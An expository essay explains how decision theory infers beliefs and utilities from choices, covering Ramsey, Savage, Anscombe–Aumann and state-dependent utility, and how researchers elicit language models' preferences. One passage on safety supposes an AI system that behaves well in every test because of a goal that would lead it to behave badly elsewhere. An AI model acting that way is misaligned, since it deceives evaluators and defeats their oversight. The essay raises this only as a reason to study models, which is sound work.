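# Inferring AI systems' beliefs and utilities from behaviour when their preferences are incoherent

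## Preferences, utilities and the idea of reading beliefs from choices

Decision theory explains an agent's choices by how probable the agent thinks various states of the world are and how much it values the outcomes its options could lead to. Given both, we can work out which option suits the agent best. We can also infer the probabilities and values from the choices we observe. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed this second kind of inference with people in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, mainly language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). The inference is most reliable when an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but the choices of AI systems are often inconsistent.

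An AI agent that steers a delivery robot must decide, before the robot leaves the depot, whether it should carry an umbrella. The agent chooses the umbrella. It may be confident of rain, or it may think rain unlikely but assign such low utility to a wet robot that a small chance of rain is enough. Suppose carrying the umbrella reduces utility by 1 unit in any weather, and going without it reduces utility only if it rains.

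| | Probability of rain, by the agent's lights | Cost of getting wet | Average cost of going without | Cost of the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that expects rain | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Agent that hates getting wet | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 1 |

Both agents take the umbrella, so the observer learns only that the probability of rain multiplied by the disutility of getting wet is more than 1. More choices of the same kind do not help much. The observer could find the exact product by making the umbrella heavier until the agent leaves it behind, but a product of 1.6 fits a probability of 0.8 and a disutility of 2 as well as it fits 0.04 and 40. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several assignments of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour equally well. The dissertation *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats it as a basic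 problem for anyone who infers beliefs and desires from behaviour.

An observer can tell the two agents apart by offering a different choice. Suppose the robot stays indoors, and the agent must choose between a battery charge that it receives only if it rains and the same charge only if the day stays dry. Getting wet no longer matters, so the first agent should bet on rain and the second on dry weather. The observer can then compare the bet on rain with a lottery whose odds are known. If the agent is indifferent between the bet and an 80% chance of the same charge, it gives rain a probability of 0.8. Combining this probability with the umbrella choices shows how much the agent minds getting wet, which no single choice could show. The method assumes that the charge is worth as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather. If it were worth more on wet days, the agent would look surer of rain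 than it is. Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) explains that the statistician Leonard Savage made this kind of independence an explicit condition of his theory of choice under uncertainty, which is the standard one.

Developers of real systems face the same problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and the paper notes that the right remedy depends on the cause. Asking the agent for its probability does not settle which cause is at work, because the number it reports may have no connection to its decisions.

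Some philosophers define belief and desire in terms of each other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, in which to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, an observer has to work out both at once.

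### Preferences and utility functions

The inference starts from a preference relation, which is a record of which option in each pair the agent would choose or ranks at least as high as the other. If the agent ranks A at least as high as B but not the reverse, it strictly prefers A. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them.

The phrase "would choose or ranks" allows for two views of preference, which have long been in dispute. Many economists hold that a preference is only a disposition to choose. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Bradley rejects the first view, arguing that a disposition to choose cannot explain the choice, but he has much more sympathy for the claim that knowledge of preferences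 ultimately rests on observing choices. The backward inference from choices requires only this weaker claim.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of whatever theory is under discussion. For a theory of choice without uncertainty, completeness and transitivity are the only axioms.

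A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a preference cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. A utility function for this agent would need

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

so u(A) would have to be greater than itself, which no number is. The trouble does not lie in a poor choice of numbers or a shortage of data, since no assignment whatever can work. In the other direction there is good news. For any finite set of options, complete and transitive preferences always have a utility function, because the agent's ranking puts the options in a line (with ties) and the observer can simply number the places.

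Numbers of this kind record only an order. Any other numbers in the same order would do equally well, so an observer cannot meaningfully average them. *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4, the other with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which puts the first pair ahead. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, which puts the second pair ahead.

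To build a scale on which distances mean something, the observer needs lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. The encyclopedia entry uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find how far Bangkok stands between the other two, the observer offers her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and the observer sets Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The scale has no natural zero or unit, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the observer could instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Bangkok would then get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

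The calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The same rule applies when nobody supplies the probabilities. An act is an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is actual, with no probabilities stated. Taking the umbrella is an act. The weights then come from the agent's credences, its degrees of belief measured from 0 to 1:

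EU(act) = Cr(S₁) × u(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × u(Oₙ),

where O₁ is the outcome of the act in state S₁, and so on for all n states. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the case of someone who finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a deadly death cap. She has credence 0.8 that it is the good kind. A tasty meal has utility 1, death −100, and staying hungry −1. Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, so she should leave the mushroom alone, at −1.

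An observer who knows her three utilities and sees her walk away learns only that she was less than about 98% sure, because eating would have been the better choice only above a credence of 99/101. An observer who does not know her utilities learns even less. When an agent chooses between acts, its probabilities and utilities are both unknown. Lotteries make the inference easier because the experimenter supplies the probabilities and has to find only the utilities, provided the agent takes the stated probabilities at face value.

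Representation theorems give the conditions under which the problem of inferring beliefs and utilities from choices has a solution. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises them, behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function together with a set of probabilities, accounts for it. Andrews warns that a coherent model, one that satisfies every axiom, may still have terrible beliefs and goals.

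### How researchers put a choice to a language model

Experimenters give a language model its options in a prompt, usually as a forced choice, a question that makes the respondent pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, label them A and B, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only the letter. One option might be that the model receives a pet parrot, and another that AI systems gain the legal right to own property.

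The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. For two answers the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature).

If the score of A is higher by 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, it answers A every time. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the scores directly from models whose internals are open. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' internals hidden, so for these models they ask the same question many times and estimate the probabilities from the answers,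 as they would with human subjects. Sampling is also the natural method for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

Researchers record a model's choices as frequencies because sampling is random and because answers can change with the order of the options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set the temperature to zero but still ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and merge the answers into one win rate. A model that always answers "A", whatever A stands for, scores 10 out of 20, and a model that has no preference and picks at random scores about 10 as well. Only separate counts for the two orders show the difference.

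*Mind the Gap* (2026) objects that the forced-choice format collapses strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. The format also makes a full table of answers weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete, because a model that must name a letter will answer for every pair, including pairs on which it has no settled ranking.

A stated preference is what an agent says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when the choice has consequences. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collect stated preferences, since the outcomes the model chooses, such as receiving a parrot, never happen. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) has the model name one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then do that task, so the choice determines whether it sorts, for example, a shorter or a longer list.

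Papers differ in which preferences they call "revealed". *Mind the Gap* includes choices in concrete but fictional scenarios, and Buchanan and Foster use the word for one-letter choices between imaginary portfolios. Wang and colleagues object to this wider usage because a model that says what it would do about a runaway trolley is only describing a hypothetical choice. The narrower sense seems preferable, because people's stated and revealed preferences are known to differ, and those of AI systems may differ too.

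### What the inference is for

One aim is to predict behaviour. People who hand decisions to an AI system cannot specify in advance what it should do in every case, so they need a way to predict its other choices from those they have seen. Ajayi and colleagues treat this as a condition of trust, because others cannot rely on an agent whose choice in one situation gives no hint of its choice in a related one. A utility function would work well for this, since a few hundred numbers would replace many thousands of comparisons.

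An observer can predict choices without a consistent ranking, however. If an agent has been recorded picking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, the observer can predict all three choices perfectly. The model that always answers "A" is even easier to predict, but its answers carry no information about what it values. A ranking that fits a model's choices in a test may also fail to predict its behaviour elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether a model does better work on a fixed task when success brings about an outcome it ranks high rather than one it ranks low. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

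A second aim is to find out what the system believes and wants. The most pressing reason is safety. A system may behave well in every test because of a goal that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Similarly, the two umbrella agents act alike until they receive a reliable forecast of a 10% chance of rain. With the costs in the table, the first agent then leaves the umbrella behind (0.1 × 2 is less than 1), while the second still takes it. Wang and colleagues add that a system's preferences may clash with those of its users, and that unstable preferences may leave it open to exploitation.

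This second aim assumes that there are beliefs and desires to find, which is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, a view they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. For an interpretationist, if a model's choices change with every rewording, the observer may have failed to identify the model's goals, or it may have none. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, but they leave the question open.

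The third aim is to find out what would be good for the system, if anything can be. Utility in the decision-theoretic sense does not settle this by itself, because it covers everything that moves an agent, including moral principles, and an agent may prefer on principle an outcome that is worse for it. To get from preferences to welfare, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) assume in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* that satisfied preferences go along with welfare in any system capable of welfare. They let models move between four virtual rooms containing letters about topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism, with one theme per room. They then compared where the models went with what they had said.

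Treating the spoken reports as evidence about welfare assumes that the models can introspect and understand the questions, and that they are motivated to answer accurately. Treating the movements as evidence assumes that the choices reflect the model's own preferences and not a trained habit of pleasing people. Incoherent preferences create a further problem. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will prefer another option to whichever one it receives, so nobody can follow the advice to give it what it prefers most.

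## How coherent choices fix probabilities and utilities

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices between lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. Frank Ramsey had already sketched, in 1926, how to infer both probabilities and utilities from choices. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, gave the proof that economists still use.

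### Utilities from lotteries

Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. A compound lottery counts as the simple lottery with the same overall chances, so a half chance of a half chance of a prize is a quarter chance of it. The theorem has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

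- Continuity: if the agent ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise.
- Independence: the agent ranks B at least as high as A if and only if it ranks "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0.

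The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* states the theorem that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so any other function v that fits the same preferences has the form v = a × u + b, where a is positive.

Suppose an agent runs a delivery service, and a parcel can arrive on time, arrive an hour late or get lost. As in the traveller example, the observer sets the utility of the worst outcome, a lost parcel, to 0 and that of the best, an on-time parcel, to 1. The observer then finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a parcel that is certain to arrive an hour late and a lottery that delivers it on time with probability p and otherwise loses it. If p is 0.7, the late parcel has a utility of 0.7.

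The observer can now predict a choice that the agent has never faced. On the coast road, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.5 and an hour late otherwise. On the mountain road, it arrives on time with probability 0.8 and gets lost otherwise. The agent finds an hour's delay as good as a lottery in which the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.7 and gets lost with probability 0.3, so by independence the observer can replace the delay with that lottery. The parcel then arrives on time by the coast road with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and gets lost with probability 0.15. Both roads now lead only to the best or the worst outcome, so the agent takes the coast road because 0.85 is more than 0.8.

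Any lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. Most of the proof consists of this reduction, which uses all four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Continuity guarantees that some value of p makes the agent indifferent. Independence permits replacing each outcome with its equivalent lottery. It also means that the agent always prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so only one value of p can make it indifferent. Transitivity ensures that the original lotteries are ranked in the same order as the reduced ones.

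The reduction also explains why the scale is unique apart from its zero and unit. Because the agent is indifferent, the late parcel's utility on any scale is 0.7 times the punctual parcel's plus 0.3 times the lost parcel's. Once the observer has fixed the utilities of the punctual and lost parcels, which sets the zero and unit, the late parcel's utility is determined too.

Many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10, which may make continuity look doubtful when one outcome is terrible. But the encyclopedia entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a minuscule chance that a car kills them. Independence describes people less well, since many violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

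People also disagree about what these utilities measure. If an agent prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing, its utility for £50 must be more than halfway between its utilities for nothing and £100. Bradley's *Decision Theory* reports an objection by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that this number doesn't separate how much the agent values money from how much it dislikes risk. Defenders of the scale reply that nobody has clearly defined the value of money apart from risk. Bradley agrees that nobody has fully separated the two, but he still thinks more than one factor may explain the preference. The dispute matters to an observer who wants to know what the agent cares about, but not to one who only wants to predict its choices between lotteries.

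### Ramsey's half-credence method

The observer of the delivery service stated all the probabilities, and the agent accepted them. Ramsey wanted to avoid supplying probabilities, so he proposed finding a proposition that the agent itself treats like a fair coin.

The agent must not care in itself whether the proposition is true. Philosophers call such a proposition ethically neutral. "It will rain on the route" is unsuitable, because rain may matter to the agent whatever happens to the parcel. "A coin tossed in some distant city lands heads" is a better candidate. Call it p. The observer offers two bets:

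- the parcel arrives on time if p is true and gets lost if p is false;
- the parcel gets lost if p is true and arrives on time if p is false.

If the agent prefers a punctual parcel to a lost one but does not care which way the bet runs, its credence in p must be one half. The algebra is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. Write c for the credence. Indifference means that

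c × u(on time) + (1 − c) × u(lost) = c × u(lost) + (1 − c) × u(on time),

which rearranges to

(2c − 1) × (u(on time) − u(lost)) = 0.

The two utilities differ, so 2c − 1 must be zero and c is 1/2. The observer needs to know only that the agent prefers one outcome to the other, not by how much. If the agent did care about p, a punctual parcel would have different utilities with heads and with tails, and the terms would not cancel. The calculation also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

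Once the observer has found a proposition p to which the agent gives credence 0.5, they can build a utility scale by repeated halving. Loss again has utility 0 and being on time has utility 1. If the agent finds a three-hour delay as good as "on time if p, lost otherwise", the three-hour delay has utility 0.5. If it finds a forty-minute delay as good as "on time if p, three hours late otherwise", the forty-minute delay has utility 0.75. Given enough different outcomes, the observer can make the scale as fine as needed.

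We can then use the scale to find the agent's credences in other propositions. Let q be the proposition that a bridge is open, and suppose the agent does not care about the bridge for its own sake. If the agent finds a forty-minute delay as good as "on time if q, lost otherwise", its credence in q is 0.75.

Bradley credits Ramsey with the first derivation of expected utility from axioms about preference, and thinks it surpasses later ones in many ways. But Ramsey didn't fully prove the result and gave little detail about how a proof would go, which may be why Savage's theory has had far more influence.

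### States, outcomes and acts

Ramsey obtained utilities first and used them to measure credences, while Savage worked in the opposite order. Savage began with states of the world, each a description that leaves out nothing relevant. An event is a set of states. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns one outcome to every state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

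| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage would use four states instead of two. Each state specifies whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The states cover all the uncertainty, so an act and a state together determine the outcome.

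The first axiom is that preferences between acts are complete and transitive. Savage thought his axioms could be read as a crude theory of how people behave, but he mainly wanted a standard of consistency, like logic, for checking his own decisions. When he noticed that three of his preferences formed a cycle, he felt much the same discomfort as when his beliefs contradicted each other. Once he compared the three side by side, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. He also considered allowing some acts to be incomparable. He guessed that this would lead nowhere, but added that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter.

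### How bets order events

The second axiom is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

In the formal version, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Suppose an agent chooses between two contracts for its robot. If it rains, one provides a battery charge and the other a new tyre, while both provide a free wash if it stays dry. If the agent prefers the first contract, it must still prefer it when both contracts replace the wash with a repair. The observer can therefore define the agent's preference given rain as its preference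 when the acts differ only in the rainy states. If the agent is indifferent between all acts given some event, the event counts as one the agent regards as virtually impossible.

The third axiom requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order given any event it considers possible. This seems false of ordinary goods. A person going on a picnic may prefer a new bathing suit to a new tennis racket, then reverse that preference on learning that there is no water nearby. Savage replies that outcomes in his sense are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a bathing suit is not one. The axiom lets the observer offer the same prize in different states and assume that the agent would want it in each.

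Savage can now define when one event is more probable than another for a given person. Suppose the person is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We ask him to pick one and offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good. Whatever happens, we replace both eggs with good ones, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

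The definition needs two more axioms. The fourth is that the choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. Someone who bets on the brown egg to win a dollar must also bet on it to win a penny. Savage admits that people may not bother to think when only a penny is at stake, and deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. The fifth is that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another, since otherwise nothing could serve as a prize.

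He saw little value in asking people which event they think more probable, because their answers might have no connection with what they do under uncertainty. A third method, asking people what they would do in a given situation, falls between that and watching what they actually do. He called it a compromise between economy and rigour. Most of the forced choices that experimenters give language models are of this kind.

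An agent's preferences between bets with the same prize rank all events from less to more probable. The ranking is complete and transitive because preferences between acts are. The third axiom ensures that no event ranks below an impossible one, since adding a chance of the better prize never makes a bet worse. The sure-thing principle ensures that, as with probabilities, two events keep their order when the same non-overlapping event is added to both. Suppose a weather station records exactly one kind of weather at noon. An agent that prefers betting on rain to betting on snow must also prefer betting on "rain or fog" to betting on "snow or fog". In fog, the first two bets both pay nothing and the last two both pay the prize, so adding fog changes outcomes only where the bets in each pair agree.

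### From an order to a number

An order with all the properties just described does not yet determine numerical probabilities, and there may be none that fit it. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a fit can be impossible even with finitely many states, as Savage notes in his second edition.

The sixth axiom closes the gap by requiring that the states divide finely enough. If the agent prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, it must be possible to divide the states into a finite number of events, each so improbable that changing either act to give that outcome on any one of them leaves the preference intact. Savage justifies this with a coin. If the agent tosses it often enough, any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes too improbable to affect the preference, even if the coin isn't fair.

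The observer can therefore divide the states into any number n of equally probable events. To measure the agent's credence in rain, the observer finds the largest number k such that the agent does not prefer a bet on k of these events to a bet on rain. The credence lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n. As n grows, this interval narrows to a single number. The proof needs only events that are nearly equally probable, which makes the intervals slightly wider, but they still narrow to the same number.

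Suppose the random device is a drum of 100 numbered balls, and someone will draw one. A state now specifies both the weather and the ball, which makes 200 states. The observer first offers the agent a choice between a battery charge if ball 1 is drawn and a charge if ball 2 is drawn, then does the same for balls 2 and 3, and so on. If the agent is always indifferent, it gives every ball the same credence, which is 0.01 because exactly one ball will be drawn. The observer doesn't have to tell the agent that the draw is fair. The observer then offers a choice between a charge if it rains and a charge if the ball's number is k or less.

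| k | The agent bets on | Its credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Rain | More than 0.20 |
| 40 | The balls | Less than 0.40 |
| 29 | Rain | More than 0.29 |
| 31 | The balls | Less than 0.31 |
| 30 | Either (indifferent) | 0.30 |

If the agent had still preferred rain at 30, its credence would lie between 0.30 and 0.31, and the observer would need a drum with more balls to narrow the range further.

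The observer can check the answer by also offering bets on dry weather. If an agent is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on 30 balls, coherence requires it to be indifferent between betting on dry weather and betting on the other 70. If it is instead indifferent between dry weather and 60 balls, its credences would have to be 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather. These do not add up to 1, so no assignment of probabilities explains both choices. People often choose in roughly this way when they do not know the odds, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961.

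### From probabilities back to utilities

Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes corresponds to a lottery. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whichever events the outcomes depend on. He then derives von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, mainly from the sure-thing principle but also from the fine division of states, and their continuity axiom from the fine division. The rest of the measurement goes as it did for the parcels.

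Suppose the agent deciding whether its robot should carry an umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The best outcome, a dry robot without an umbrella, has utility 1, and the worst, a wet robot, has utility 0. The observer offers a choice between a robot that is certain to stay dry but carries an umbrella and an act that leaves the robot dry without an umbrella if the ball is numbered 90 or less and soaks it otherwise. If the agent is indifferent, the umbrella outcome has utility 0.9. Going without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the agent chooses the umbrella. It would leave the umbrella at the depot only if its credence in rain fell below 0.1. The additional bets single out one combination of belief and desire from the infinitely many that are compatible with the umbrella choice alone.

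A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as a delivery that may arrive at any instant within an hour. If the agent ranks every outcome of one act at least as high as a second act taken as a whole, it must rank the first act at least as high as the second. Likewise, if it ranks every outcome of the first act no higher than the second act, it must rank the first act no higher than the second.

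Gaifman and Liu (2017) sum up the result in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine exactly one probability distribution over the states. They also determine the utilities of the outcomes once the observer has chosen the zero and unit of the scale, as before. The agent ranks acts by their expected utility. The probabilities are finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

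### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann found a much shorter derivation, which mixes known and unknown probabilities. JonahS explains their two kinds of lottery in *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*. A roulette lottery has physical probabilities, like those of a fair wheel. A horse lottery depends on an event such as a race, for which no physical probabilities are available.

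In their theory an act assigns a roulette lottery to each state instead of a definite outcome. A ticket might give a 50% chance of a battery charge if it rains and a 20% chance if it stays dry. The lecture *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) builds the theory on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The observer can mix two acts by mixing their roulette lotteries state by state, and can then apply the independence axiom to the mixtures. Two further assumptions are that the agent does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race, and that it ranks roulette lotteries in the same way in every state. The value of an act is then

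Cr(rain) × (expected utility of its lottery if it rains) + Cr(dry) × (expected utility of its lottery if it stays dry).

Savage needs endlessly divisible states, but two states are now enough. The observer can measure the agent's credence in rain by comparing a bet on rain with a roulette ticket of known odds, as with the first two umbrella agents.

This saving requires the agent to take the stated chances at face value. If it treats every "30%" as 40%, it will be indifferent at a stated 30% when its credence in rain is 0.4, and the observer will wrongly record 0.3. This error can't arise with Savage's drum, because the agent's own choices show what credence it gives each ball.

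### Preferences over every conceivable act

Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences between all possible acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. With 200 states and only three outcomes, there are 3²⁰⁰ acts, a 96-digit number, and even 200 states are too few because the sixth axiom requires infinitely many. Bradley's *Decision Theory* treats the assumption that the agent has all these preferences as important enough to list as an extra axiom.

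Many of these acts are impossible to perform. The measurement of the umbrella outcome used an act that soaks the robot when ball 91 comes up, even under a clear sky. The proof also needs constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, because the theory ranks outcomes by comparing these acts. One of them soaks the robot with rain even on dry days.

Aumann put this kind of objection to Savage in a letter in 1971. According to Bradley, Savage replied that such acts are like construction lines in geometry, and that someone can say whether an act would be attractive even if it is not available. Bradley finds this unconvincing. A life insurance payment has a different worth to someone who is alive than to someone who is dead, so the third axiom fails unless the outcome is "payment and dead". But then there must also be an act that yields "payment and dead" in states where the person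 is alive. The more detail the observer adds to the outcomes to satisfy the third axiom, the more acts become self-contradictory. If the observer instead keeps the simpler outcomes and lets their worth vary with the state, the choices no longer fix the probabilities.

The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only if the agent thinks its choice has no influence on which state is actual, so the observer must describe the states accordingly. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The smoker's possible ages at death would be unsuitable states, though natural ones to choose, because smoking makes an early death more likely. The observer would have to use other states, such as the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. To choose suitable states, the observer must already know which events the agent thinks its acts can affect, but the theorem was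 supposed to reveal the agent's beliefs. Bradley calls this a fundamental difficulty and notes that the literature on identifying beliefs has almost entirely ignored it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids it but yields less definite probabilities.

Even ordinary preferences can be hard to observe, because one choice may change the situation in which the next would be made. Savage imagines a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, nobody can find out how he ranked the other two, since he may feel differently about them now that he is about to swim. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution. The man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets the one he ranked higher, so he has a reason to rank them truthfully. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid the problem by asking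 about each pair in a fresh conversation.

These demands differ in kind from transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Bradley follows the philosopher Patrick Suppes in separating axioms that express rationality from structural axioms, which make the proof work. Suppes counted the fifth and sixth axioms as structural, and the philosopher James Joyce added completeness and the requirement of preferences over every act. No utility function fits cyclic preferences, but an agent with no view about being soaked by rain on a dry day may still be coherent. Its choices may just be too few to single out one set of credences and utilities.

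## Why coherent choices still leave beliefs and desires open

Suppose an agent has preferences over every conceivable act, and they satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms. His theorem then lets an observer infer a single probability distribution, but only on the assumption that each outcome is worth as much to the agent in one state as in another. No choice between acts can test this assumption, and without it almost any probability distribution will fit the agent's preferences.

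### Prizes that are worth more in some states

Take an agent that has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values outcomes in the same way whatever the weather. A second agent has a credence of 0.8 in rain, but its utilities are 0.625 times the first agent's in rain and 2.5 times the first agent's in dry weather. For an act that yields x in rain and y in dry weather, the second agent's expected utility is

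0.8 × 0.625 × u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5 × u(y) = 0.5 × u(x) + 0.5 × u(y),

which is also the first agent's. The two agents therefore make the same choice between any two acts.

Bets on Savage's drum of numbered balls do not distinguish the two agents. For the second agent, a bet on rain with a prize of utility 1 on the first agent's scale is worth 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A bet on balls 1 to 50 wins half the time in either weather, so it is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5), which is also 0.5. The second agent is indifferent between the bets, so the observer infers that its credence in rain is 0.5 when it is actually 0.8.

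The second agent satisfies Savage's third and fourth axioms, which require the same ranking of outcomes in every state and the same choice of bets whatever the prize. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number changes neither the order of the outcomes nor the choice of bets.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe for a finite number of states. Let p be the probabilities that the theorem assigns and q any other probabilities, with every value in both above zero. Replacing p with q and multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) leaves every act's expected utility unchanged, because q(s) × p(s)/q(s) = p(s). Ramsey's method has the same weakness. The second agent is indifferent between betting on rain and betting against it, so it passes his test for a credence of one half. Ramsey required that the agent not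 care about the proposition itself, but Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away.

Choosing the representation in which utilities stay constant can still leave beliefs open, because what counts as constant can depend on the unit. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this with an example about currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth one crown if the central bank holds interest rates and half a crown if it raises them. A trader who values money in proportion to its amount doesn't care whether a bet pays one dollar if the bank holds or one dollar if it raises. An observer who treats the dollar as constant concludes that the trader's credence that the bank will hold is 1/2. But a crown is worth one dollar if the bank holds and two if it raises, so the trader values a bet that pays two crowns if the bank holds as much as one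 that pays one crown if it raises. An observer who treats the crown as constant therefore concludes that the same credence is 1/3.

The economist Edi Karni calls state-independent utility a convention. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, he argues that no choice could refute it, because it has no consequences for choice.

The difference between the two agents can still affect their choices. If both see clouds that are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, their credences in rain rise to about 0.67 and 0.89, and their choices still match. But if both receive a forecast they trust completely and adopt a credence of 0.1, the first agent is indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on 10 balls. The second gives rain a weight of 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.0625 and dry weather a weight of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so it prefers even a bet on 3 balls to a bet on rain. An observer who knew that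 both had accepted the forecast could tell them apart.

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler base a theory on how an agent's preferences shift when it learns how likely the states are. Karni and the economist Philippe Mongin develop the theory further in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* and show that it yields a unique probability. This probability may differ from the one that Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives, even when preferences look state-independent.

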